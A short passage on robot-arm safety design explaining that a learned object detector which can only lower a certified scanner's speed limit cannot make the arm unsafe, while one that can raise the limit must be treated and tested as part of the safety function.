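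A manufacturer can design the layer so that safety depends less on a learned detector. If a certified scanner sets the speed limit and the detector can only lower it, a mistake by the detector can't make the arm move faster than the scanner allows. If the detector can also raise the limit, for example by classifying an approaching object as a slow vehicle or exempting the block the arm is about to grasp, people's safety depends on the detector, so the manufacturer has to treat it as part of the safety function and test it accordingly.
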